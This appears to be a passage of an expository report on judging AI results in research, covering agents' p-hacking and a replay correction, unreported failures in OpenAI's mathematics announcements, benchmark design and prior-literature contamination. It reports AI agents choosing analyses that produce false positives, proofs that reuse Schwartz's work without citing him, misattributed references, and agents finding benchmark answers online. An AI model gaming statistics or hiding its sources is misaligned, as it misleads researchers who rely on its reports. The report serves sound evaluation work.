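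The adjustment also requires counting every trial, including unreported ones, and logs help with this. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for faults in AI-written projects. It was right 51 percent of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time with the logs and code, though it still raised false alarms on 30 percent of the sound projects. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) notes that agents make extra comparisons very easy to run, and describes audits of completed agent sessions for signs of p-hacking.

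Even a complete log may undercount the search, because the agent would have tried other analyses on slightly different data. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses, and an adjustment similar to Bonferroni's raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In reruns on parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a related difficulty in a study by Bertran and colleagues, where about a third of 1,120 items recovered from AI analyses didn't fit a fixed list of analytic choices.

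Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring the agent's selection directly, which is possible because an agent can repeat its work from scratch. Their *replay correction* works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value, p.
2. The researchers draw many smaller random samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They separate the samples where it gives a p-value of p or lower from the rest.
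3. They rerun the agent on samples from both groups and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. Call this rate a in the favourable group and b in the other.
4. The corrected p-value is p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

If the results don't affect the agent's choice of analysis, a equals b and the p-value stays the same. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported p = 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6 percent of favourable samples (a) and 7.2 percent of the others (b). Adjusting for this difference raises the p-value to 0.043.

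In the simulated trials with no effects, this correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98 to about 5 percent. But it needs hundreds or thousands of reruns, and when the programme did raise employment, by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in only 49.5 percent of trials, compared with 79 percent for a test planned in advance. The method also assumes that the agent selects similarly on small and large samples, and it doesn't correct for a person changing the prompt after seeing the results.

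*Preregistration*, which means publishing the planned analysis before collecting the data, avoids most of these losses. It also makes research less flexible, because anything unexpected in the data needs a new study to confirm it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that preregistration fails when a language model makes the measurements, for example by labelling texts, because a researcher can privately try many prompts and then register the one that worked.

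They therefore propose registering the prompt and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on two tasks where the claimed effect didn't exist. Among the cases that produced a false effect on one model, 73.9 percent on one task and 72.7 percent on the other did not produce it on the next model. In a preregistered test, six of seven did not. But on one task they counted any rate of 53 percent or more as a false effect, when the true rate was 50 percent. A model guessing at random on 100 items would reach 53 percent about 31 percent of the time, so some of these effects may have been noise that wouldn't have lasted anyway.

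*Independent replication*, in which another team collects new data, also catches faults in the original data and equipment. In the employment simulations, the agents' analyses were significant on about 5 percent of new datasets with no effect and 68 percent of those with the 6.2-point effect. New data can therefore help separate true findings from false ones, but one failed replication doesn't refute a finding. Replication also takes about as much money and work as the original experiment, which may be a few dollars for a benchmark but months of work for a laboratory finding.

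### Why formal proofs are immune

Checking a formal proof involves no measurement error, so a sound checker never passes a false theorem by luck. The same is true of other objects that a program can check exactly. A circle packing whose radii sum to 2.63598 has that sum whether it was the first packing tried or the best of a million.

A benchmark score is exact only for one set of questions and one set of answers, but people use it to predict how a method will do on other questions. If they picked the method because it scored highest, that prediction tends to be too high, which is called the winner's curse. Laboratory findings have the same weakness because samples and instruments vary. If a team screens 10,000 compounds and reports the one with the strongest effect, a repeat measurement will probably show a weaker effect.

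This problem can also affect claims about a system's ability to find proofs. Suppose a team tries 100 prompts on a set of open conjectures and reports the prompt that settled the most. Even if every proof is valid, the winning prompt may be no better than the others.

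## Unreported failures and unknown success rates

A system's success rate is the number of problems it solved divided by the number it tried. People who announce AI results in mathematics publish the first number but often leave out the second. Adamczewski and Bloom call the resulting list of solutions "a numerator without a denominator". If ten announced proofs came from 20 attempted problems, the system solved half of them, but if they came from 2,000, it solved one in 200. The proofs are equally valid in both cases, but someone using the second system should expect far more failures for each success.

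### What announcements leave out

Tao made this complaint in August 2026, in an essay based on his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. There is plenty of evidence about what AI can do in mathematics, he writes, but people gathered most of it without scientific controls. They announce successes but not failures, and often omit the number of attempts, the amount of computing, the human help and the overlap with earlier literature. Some have non-scientific incentives, and some confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they want it to be true.

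Tao also states the general claim about AI's ability with its details left unspecified: *some* AI tools will, at *some* expense and with *some* human supervision, accomplish *some* research-level tasks in *some* fields, with *some* success rate. The announcement of a proof specifies the tool and the task. If it omits the attempts, the cost and the human help, readers can take the same proof as support for a weak claim or a very strong one.

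Human help can be hard to see in a finished proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to chatbots in December 2025. GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make each problem seem easier than it was. Price would then give a proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, repeating this until one looked workable. The final proof doesn't show how many rounds this took or how many problems in the batch remained unsolved.

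Adamczewski and Bloom add another fault to Tao's list. Nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems, so when a new model proves something, we don't know whether an older one could have proved it.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of its Astra model had produced new results on ten problems. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that OpenAI gave a cost for the successes but didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Even the cost was unclear. Willison understood it as less than $2,000 per problem. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as putting the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000. If that is the total for all ten, the average was about $200 per problem.

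OpenAI disclosed a little more in September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The company said it had set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, according to a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). Six of the seven Millennium problems were open at the time, so readers could at least tell that OpenAI had tried about ten problems to get this proof.

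### Early counts on Erdős problems

In January 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven made the first public attempt to count failures. Their website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, records language models' attempts on open problems, most of them by GPT-5.2 Pro at the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that 1 to 2 percent of the attempts on Erdős problems succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

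According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao estimated that month that 1 to 2 percent of open problems were simple enough for the tools of the time to solve with minimal human help. The database gives the same range, but for the share of attempts that succeed. The two figures would agree if a model nearly always solved the problems within its reach and each problem got about the same number of attempts.

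Volunteers can contribute attempts to the database, and they may be less likely to write up a dull failure than a near miss. The site marks a problem as "solved" if the model claimed to have solved it, so the successes need sorting by hand. Reviewers can label a solution as incorrect, already known, trivial, or a "technicality", meaning that it fits the wording of the problem but misses the intended question.

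Google DeepMind also published two counts. In January, according to Quanta Magazine, a team it led used its Gemini model on 700 conjectures listed as open on Bloom's website, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May a second team reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom found that those nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and variants. By their count, the agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. In one of the others, the answer depended on which of several meanings of "density" Erdős had in mind.

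All these figures are now history. They describe models from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have replaced them.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given its model. The release was far more open than the August announcement. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and estimated that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the premium version of its chatbot. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that computing at between $100 and $1,000. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs,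 which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

We can now calculate a success rate, but it depends on what counts as a success:

372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

This includes partial results. OpenAI described the 372 as results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that the company claims full solutions for 63 percent of the problems, and solutions of special cases for another 27 percent. The rate for full solutions is therefore

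0.63 × 372 / 4,000 ≈ 234 / 4,000 ≈ 5.9%.

Special cases add about 100 problems, or 2.5 percent of those tried. The three withdrawals would bring the first rate no lower than 9.2 percent. Counting papers instead of problems would give 722 out of 4,000, or 18 percent, which is too high because many of the problems have more than one paper.

The average of three hours per result leaves out the failures, which made up more than 90 percent of the problems. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, then at $100 to $1,000 each, the 4,000 attempts would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The true cost could be higher, because an agent can stop early if it finds a proof but may otherwise use up its whole budget.

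The average also hides exceptions. One of the most important manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said this result didn't come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean it needed far more than three hours of computing. The proof is therefore poor evidence of what a single prompt and a few hundred dollars can produce.

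The ten reasoning summaries cover less than 3 percent of the results, and all of them describe successes. Summaries of failed attempts would also have been useful, because they could help distinguish a model that nearly solved 500 more problems from one that made no progress on the other 3,600.

### Why an earlier rate was 45 percent

Leech and colleagues note that 9.3 percent is well below the 45 percent that OpenAI gave in an earlier announcement. They don't describe the problems used to calculate the earlier figure, and the two rates can't be compared without that information.

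The mix of problems could explain the whole difference. Suppose a system solves 60 percent of moderately hard problems and 4 percent of very hard ones. If 73 percent of the problems are moderately hard, its overall rate is

0.73 × 60% + 0.27 × 4% ≈ 45%.

If only 9.5 percent of them are, the rate falls to 9.3 percent, even though the system hasn't changed. A company would see a similar drop if it first tried problems it expected to solve and then tried a much wider set.

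The computing budgets may have differed too. Leech and colleagues observe that three hours of computing per result rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. One announcement may also have counted partial results while the other did not. A fair comparison would need both systems to try the same problems with the same computing budget and the same definition of success.

### A fixed set of problems

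FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of open conjectures, was designed to meet these conditions. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website, looking for the most interesting and difficult. Each had to be significant enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom roughly estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

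Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no human guidance or internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Adamczewski and Bloom publish the code and report the outcome for all 68 conjectures. Readers therefore know the number of problems, the cost and the amount of human help, and that different models face the same test. The remaining fault on the list, overlap with earlier literature, depends on which problems are chosen, and an open problem has no published solution to copy.

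These were the scores at the launch on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra solved a third conjecture in this run. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom measured its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. The failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and excluded the third success because it had cost $405, which was over the limit they had fixed in advance. Counting it would have raised the score to 4.4 percent.

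With so few successes, the scores are imprecise. If we calculate credible intervals as in the section on pass@k, two successes in 68 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent on conjectures like these. No successes in 68 are compatible with a rate of up to about 5 percent. The intervals overlap, so the scores alone are only weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra was better than the other four models. (Its reruns, in which it solved the same two conjectures every time, make the case much stronger.)

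The scores also underestimate mathematical ability because each proof must be formalised. OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep theorem.

Epoch AI concluded in September that AI breakthroughs on problems like these were "real but still fairly uncommon", but that conclusion soon needed updating. According to its benchmark page, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25 percent) had been solved in about two months, as of 29 October. Many of them were solved in OpenAI's October release.

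However, the 25 percent includes every success by anyone, at any cost, with or without AI, so it isn't the success rate of any one system. People outside the benchmark may have made a handful of failed attempts on the other 51 conjectures or many thousands, so the number of attempts is again unknown, even though the number of problems is fixed.

### Does a low success rate mean the successes were lucky?

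A system that solves 372 problems, 9.3 percent of those it tries, did not necessarily get lucky 372 times. Problems differ in difficulty, and very different systems can have the same overall success rate, like A and B in the section on pass@k.

As before, let p be the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. The success rate estimates the average of p over all the problems. Now suppose we rerun the system on the problems it solved. A problem gets solved the first time with probability p, and both times with probability p², so

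success rate on the reruns = (average of p²) / (average of p).

Here are three ways to get the same 9.3 percent:

| Chances of solving the problems | First run | Rerun on solved problems | Rerun on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3% for every problem | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 100% for 9.3% of problems, 0% for the rest | 9.3% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% for 5% of problems, 40% for 12%, 0% for the rest | 9.3% | 64% | 3.7% |

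Every success in the first row was lucky, and none in the second row was. The average of p² is always at least the square of the average of p, so a system rerun on the problems it has already solved should do at least as well as it did overall, and usually much better.

The reruns of GPT-6 Astra resemble the second row. The model solved only 3 percent of the conjectures in the benchmark run, but it succeeded in all eight further attempts at the two it had solved, and each attempt cost less than $300. The sample is tiny and comes from a different model than the one behind the October release, but it shows that a model can solve very few problems and still solve those few reliably. OpenAI could find out which row the October model resembles by rerunning it on a random sample of the 372 problems.

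A proof found by luck is still valid if a sound checker accepts it. A low success rate is more worrying when the checking is unreliable. Suppose the model writes a wrong proof whenever it fails, and human reviewers accept 2 percent of the wrong ones. With 234 correct proofs among 4,000 attempts, they would also accept about 75 false ones, so nearly a quarter of the accepted proofs would be false. If the model had solved 45 percent of the problems, the same reviewers would accept 1,800 correct proofs and 44 false ones, so only about 2 percent of the accepted proofs would be false.

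This matters for the October release because only 42 percent of it came with a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues. The three withdrawals suggest that errors were much rarer than in this example, but that count covers only the first four days. The model may also have reported that it had no solution for most of the problems it couldn't solve, which would leave far fewer wrong proofs for reviewers to catch.

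### Predicting success on the next problem

A success rate of 9.3 percent is a reasonable forecast for a new problem picked at random in the same way as the 4,000, but a much worse one for any particular problem, because the rate varies widely between groups of problems. In the same month as OpenAI's release, the best system in First Proof (2026) solved nine of ten research problems, all of which had known solutions of at most 12 pages.

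The success rate also varied within the October release and, surprisingly, was higher for the most important problems. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs include 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI ranked as most important. OpenAI may not have tried all 500, so its success rate on them was at least 18 percent, about twice the overall rate. Important problems may be no harder than obscure ones, OpenAI may have used more computing on them, or the ranking may favour problems that AI handles well.

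Successes can also come in clusters. Seven problems in FrontierMath Erdős concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom think a single new insight might settle all seven, though that would surprise them. A model that found this insight would gain about 10 percentage points at once. The credible intervals above treat each conjecture as an independent test, so they make the scores look more certain than they are.

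These clusters and differences in difficulty also make it hard to measure progress from published rates. Here are the counts from 2026 for which the number of problems tried is known:

| Effort | Date | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, with Gemini | January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, formal proofs | May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | September | 68 | 2 | 3% |
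| OpenAI, unreleased model | October | about 4,000 | 372 (234 fully) | 9.3% (5.9%) |

AI systems certainly improved over those months, but the table's steadily rising rates are a bad measure of how fast. The first two rows cover Erdős problems of every level of difficulty, the third covers only a selection of the hardest, and the fourth covers problems from most areas of mathematics. Two of the efforts also required formal proofs. GPT-6 Astra's 3 percent is probably a much greater improvement on May's 2.5 percent than it looks, because Bloom had deliberately left out the easy problems.

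A mathematician who wonders whether the October model could solve her problem therefore can't learn much from the overall rate. She would learn more from the model's results on the 20 or 30 problems most like hers, including its failures.

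## When the answer was already in the literature

Even a full account of attempts and costs doesn't tell us how much of a solution already existed. Tao counts this among the facts that announcements leave out, and calls it the "degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". Earlier work can enter a result in at least four ways:

- The answer was in the training data, and the model reproduces it.
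- An agent finds the answer on a web page or in a paper while it works on the problem.
- The decisive idea comes from earlier work on a related problem, and the write-up doesn't credit it.
- The system combines known techniques in a way that nobody had tried.

Remembering an answer or looking it up is retrieval, while combining known techniques is how people do much of their own research. Uncredited borrowing is the hardest to place, because readers can easily mistake a borrowed idea for a new one. (Adding the citation would make the paper honest, but it wouldn't change how the system found the proof.)

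### The Erdős problems of October 2025

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney noticed on Bloom's website that Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which located a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

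Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found papers he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

The references ChatGPT supplied made the origin of these solutions clear, but the announcement obscured it. The searches were still useful. Google's Gemini later found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089 without its author realising. By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature searches like these.

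Retrieval is harder to spot when a model presents a proof without a reference. The Decoder reported Tao's warning that several AI "solutions" to supposedly open problems matched already published results. Someone has to search the literature to rule this out. Even Bloom missed ten papers on problems he catalogues, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a proof is new.

Automated searches have the same weakness. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested a program for checking novelty on papers their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known. Where the program had a faithful Lean version of a withdrawn paper's result, it never found the original. The originals, by Hardy and Littlewood among others, were older than electronic preprints. For one withdrawn paper, the program found an earlier source for a different result, which the paper had openly credited, but missed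 the theorem from around 1928 that had led to the withdrawal.

### Where reproduction ends and research begins

Adamczewski and Bloom turned Tao's phrase into the spectrum described earlier, from copying a solution to recombining known techniques. The 1981 remark belongs at the copying end, but many other cases are harder to place.

One of the best documented cases comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. In 2025 the geometer Richard Schwartz published a proof that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band, settling a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof he posed a variant in which the band consists of flat triangles that can stretch or shrink in certain ways, so that nobody could simply cite his theorem.

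Three of the four AI systems solved the variant. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that all three translated Schwartz's published proof into the new setting. One solution followed his paper line by line in places and kept his terminology and labels (B, T, D and H) without citing him. Another cited two older authors but not Schwartz. The third cited him, but only as background for the second half of its proof.

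Before the test, Schwartz estimated in writing that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. He had spent about four years, on and off, on the original. By this estimate, using his idea removed most of the problem's difficulty for the systems. Adapting it still took some skill, since the fourth system tried to apply his theorem directly, where it doesn't hold. One of the successful systems also surprised the referees with a construction from six triangles for the second half of the proof.

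Another model relied less on its source. A TechCrunch story, reposted on Slashdot as *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, describes how ChatGPT, while working on an Erdős problem, found a 2013 forum post in which the mathematician Noam Elkies had solved a similar one. ChatGPT's final proof departed from his on significant points and settled a version of the Erdős problem more fully. The solution to Erdős problem 1196, which Liam Price found with ChatGPT, appears to depend even less on earlier work. Nature reported that its strategy surprised specialists, which suggests that the approach wasn't standard in their field, though it could still have been familiar in another.

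Schwartz's estimate suggests making the spectrum more precise by asking how much harder the problem becomes without the source. In the measure used earlier, a paper contributes one bit for each doubling of the system's success rate that comes from reading it. If the rate is about the same with or without the paper, the paper contributed almost nothing, even if the proof cites it. Researchers can measure this for a paper that an agent reads while it works. But if the model read the paper in training, they would need an otherwise similar model that never saw it, and such a model rarely exists.

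A new combination of old techniques is not necessarily deep. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even famously difficult problems may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed. A proof can therefore be new and solve a hard problem without containing a significant new idea.

### Disputes over prior work and credit

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications led to a dispute about whether it was new at all. Soon after Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025, critics pointed out that a method Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 also needs 48. It rests on this identity:

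x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each of the 16 entries in the product matrix is a sum of four terms, so it takes two products of the form (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁), or 32 for the whole matrix. The products x₁x₂ depend only on the row of the first matrix, so 8 of them are enough for all the entries. The products y₁y₂ depend only on the column of the second matrix, which adds another 8, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

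However, the identity works only if y₂x₂ = x₂y₂, which is true for numbers but generally false when the x's and y's are themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't need this condition, so one can cut a large matrix into 16 blocks, treat the blocks as entries, and repeat. For large n × n matrices, this takes about n^2.792 operations, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's 1969 method, though other methods already had lower exponents. So AlphaEvolve improved on the earlier record for methods that work on blocks, but not for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers. The older methods are evidence against a broad claim of novelty, but not evidence that AlphaEvolve retrieved its method, because they solve an easier problem in a different way.

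Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, became the subject of a dispute over what information it had access to. In February 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, described giving it a question that his team had answered but not yet published. Certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles, and the team wanted to know how the same pieces could reach many different species. Within two days the system suggested the team's answer, which was that the particles pick up tails from different viruses, and each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it could access his computer, and the company said no.

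The unpublished paper was therefore probably not the source. But New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team, which had already shown that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. The researchers then thought the tails came only from viruses in the same cell, and the system may have reached the answer because it overlooked this limitation. Penadés said "everything was already published, but in different bits". If so, the system combined published findings and added one step missing from the literature, and the question indicated which step to look for.

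The dispute over OpenAI's proof on quantum Yang–Mills theory was about credit. In November 2026 a committee of five outside experts accepted the computer-checked proof that a basic version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the earlier human work the proof rests on had not received proper credit.

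*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes a similar reliance on earlier work in OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations. On Gamburd's account, the AI assembled its strategy from a human research programme. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years on the simpler equations of an ideal fluid, constructing solutions that break down. In August, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI, had extended the programme considerably.

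A proof assistant doesn't check whether a result is new, as *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI and mathematics endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, therefore asks mathematicians to search actively for the sources of an AI result, and to say so explicitly if they can't find a satisfactory attribution. This is sensible, but it relies on people who know the field, since a language model can't list the training texts that led it to an idea.

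### How often systems find or borrow answers

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that search the web while answering three common benchmarks of factual and expert questions. On about 3 percent of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark, with its answers, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percent. Over a whole benchmark, the effect is at most about half a point, which would rarely matter for an average score. It matters much more for a single celebrated success, because the agent could have found that answer online.

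Borrowed ideas seem to be far more common than copied answers. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to check 50 research documents written by AI systems for overlap with existing work. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24 percent) either paraphrased the method of an earlier paper or borrowed heavily from one. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the researchers who wrote the source papers. Another 32 percent of the documents overlapped partly with earlier work. The documents didn't acknowledge their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors couldn't reliably catch the borrowing.

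With only 50 documents, the true rate of heavy borrowing could be from about 14 to 37 percent, and newer models may differ. The instructions to the experts probably affected the result too. Earlier studies had asked experts how novel AI-written ideas seemed, and an expert who isn't looking for a source can easily mistake an unfamiliar idea for a new one.

The First Proof referees also judged attribution and found similar faults. Of 39 AI-written solutions, at least 23 had a problem with references, and at least 15 of those failed to cite a relevant work. One solution attributed its key step to a paper that doesn't contain it. But a missing citation doesn't prove that the system used the uncited work. When two solutions to a logic problem resembled published work by Dan Turetsky, a referee thought it "reasonably likely" that the systems had encountered it, partly because the problem shared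 keywords with the title of his paper.

### Five defences and what they miss

Researchers have tried several ways to keep known answers out of a test:

| Defence | What it prevents | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Use open problems | Copying a known complete solution | Forgotten solutions and borrowed ideas |
| Use solved but unpublished problems | Copying the authors' solution | Stray drafts and closely related papers |
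| Block the web | Finding the answer during the test | Anything in the training data |
| Supply only literature up to some date | Reading later papers during the test | Anything in the training data |
| Train the model only on older texts | Knowing later ideas at all | Misdated texts and hints in the question |

How well open problems rule out a known answer depends on how thoroughly people have searched for existing solutions. FrontierMath Erdős lowers the risk by using well-known conjectures, for which a published solution would be hard to overlook. The protection ends once somebody solves a problem, because the solution can enter the training data of later models, which may then reproduce it. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) suggests comparing all models only on conjectures that were still unsolved when the newest model's training data ended.

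First Proof uses unpublished problems that its organisers know are solvable, and they can compare an AI solution with a human one. *First Proof* (2026) posted the first batch of ten research questions in February 2026 and put the encrypted answers online, but a solution to one question soon surfaced. Scientific American reported that the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, who wrote the question, had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, which the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had saved.

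For the second, stricter batch, Abouzaid and colleagues asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. Before the test, the contributors could show the problems to AI systems only through services that promised not to keep the text. They tried several leading models on each problem for up to 30 minutes, and the organisers dropped two candidates after the models found results in the literature that nearly solved them. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten problems.

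The organisers then ran four systems themselves: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university-built programs that call public models repeatedly. Each had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was correct or needed only minor repairs. The computing for a full set cost from $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to $4,799 for the most expensive university program.

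Seven out of ten is good evidence that these systems could prove research-level statements whose proofs they had not seen. It is weaker evidence of new ideas, because the organisers told referees to give any correct solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. Schwartz's problem therefore counts as solved, and so does a problem on random processes that one system solved by an approach new to the referees. The systems tended to do best when a problem resembled something in the literature.

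The third batch, in October 2026, also let systems consult the literature. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), web search was on for the three highest-scoring systems, which solved nine, seven and four problems. The other two solved three and none. The systems and their underlying models differed, so the scores don't show how much the searching helped.

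Researchers can block the whole web or only the sites likely to hold the answers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested agents on finding errors in First Proof solutions, for which the referees' reports are online. It blocked First Proof's website and GitHub, where people share code and data, and audited the list of pages the agents visited. A list of blocked sites can miss copies elsewhere, and Han and colleagues found signs that Hugging Face wasn't the only source of leaked answers. Blocking the whole web avoids this problem but also removes legitimate research tools.

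A compromise is to disconnect the agent from the web and give it a fixed library of papers from before a cutoff date. Adamczewski tested three models this way on 100 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, with a limit of $200 per conjecture. Each model was run with and without an offline library of papers from 2022 or earlier, which FrontierMath Erdős also uses. The library made no difference to accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 28 or 29 percent of the conjectures in every set-up, and the other two models solved between 36 and 41 percent.

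We can't conclude from this that the literature is useless to AI systems. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the test could have missed a small benefit. The models may already have learned what they needed from the same papers in training. There may also have been little to find, since 47 percent of the full collection of 492 conjectures concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no links or references. The snapshot is also only a partial defence, because it limits what the agent can read during the test but not what the models learned in training, and all three had learned from texts written after 2022.

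**Models trained on older texts.** Training a model only on texts from before a discovery would also prevent it from recalling that discovery. Hassabis has proposed testing whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Researchers have begun to build such models. Ranke-4B, a family of language models from a group that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, has versions trained on texts up to 1913, 1929 and later years. But they learned from about 80 billion tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models learned from 36 trillion, about 450 times as many. If a model like this failed to make a discovery, the cause could be its weak general ability.

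A success would need checking too. Scans of old books can have wrong dates or modern introductions, and a person who knows the answer may give it away in the question. Asking how gravity might bend space, for example, supplies much of Einstein's idea. It may also help to start with easier targets. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes new mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity, from new solutions within a framework, such as Schwarzschild's description of the space around a single mass. A model trained only on texts from before 1916 could try to derive Schwarzschild's solution, which he published that year.

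### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed withholding even more. His *AlphaZero Test* is named after DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go from the rules alone. As Gamburd describes it, a theorem-proving system gets the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan stated it, with no outside data or theory, and has to determine whether it is true.

The conjecture is easy to state. If we multiply out

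x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴ …,

we get x − 24x² + 252x³ − …, and τ(n) is the number in front of xⁿ. Ramanujan conjectured in 1916 that for every prime number p,

|τ(p)| ≤ 2p^(11/2).

For p = 2 the two sides are 24 and about 90.5, and for p = 3 they are 252 and about 842. Checking more primes by computer cannot prove the statement for all of them. Pierre Deligne completed a proof in 1974, using a large body of algebraic geometry that he and others had developed over decades for more general questions.

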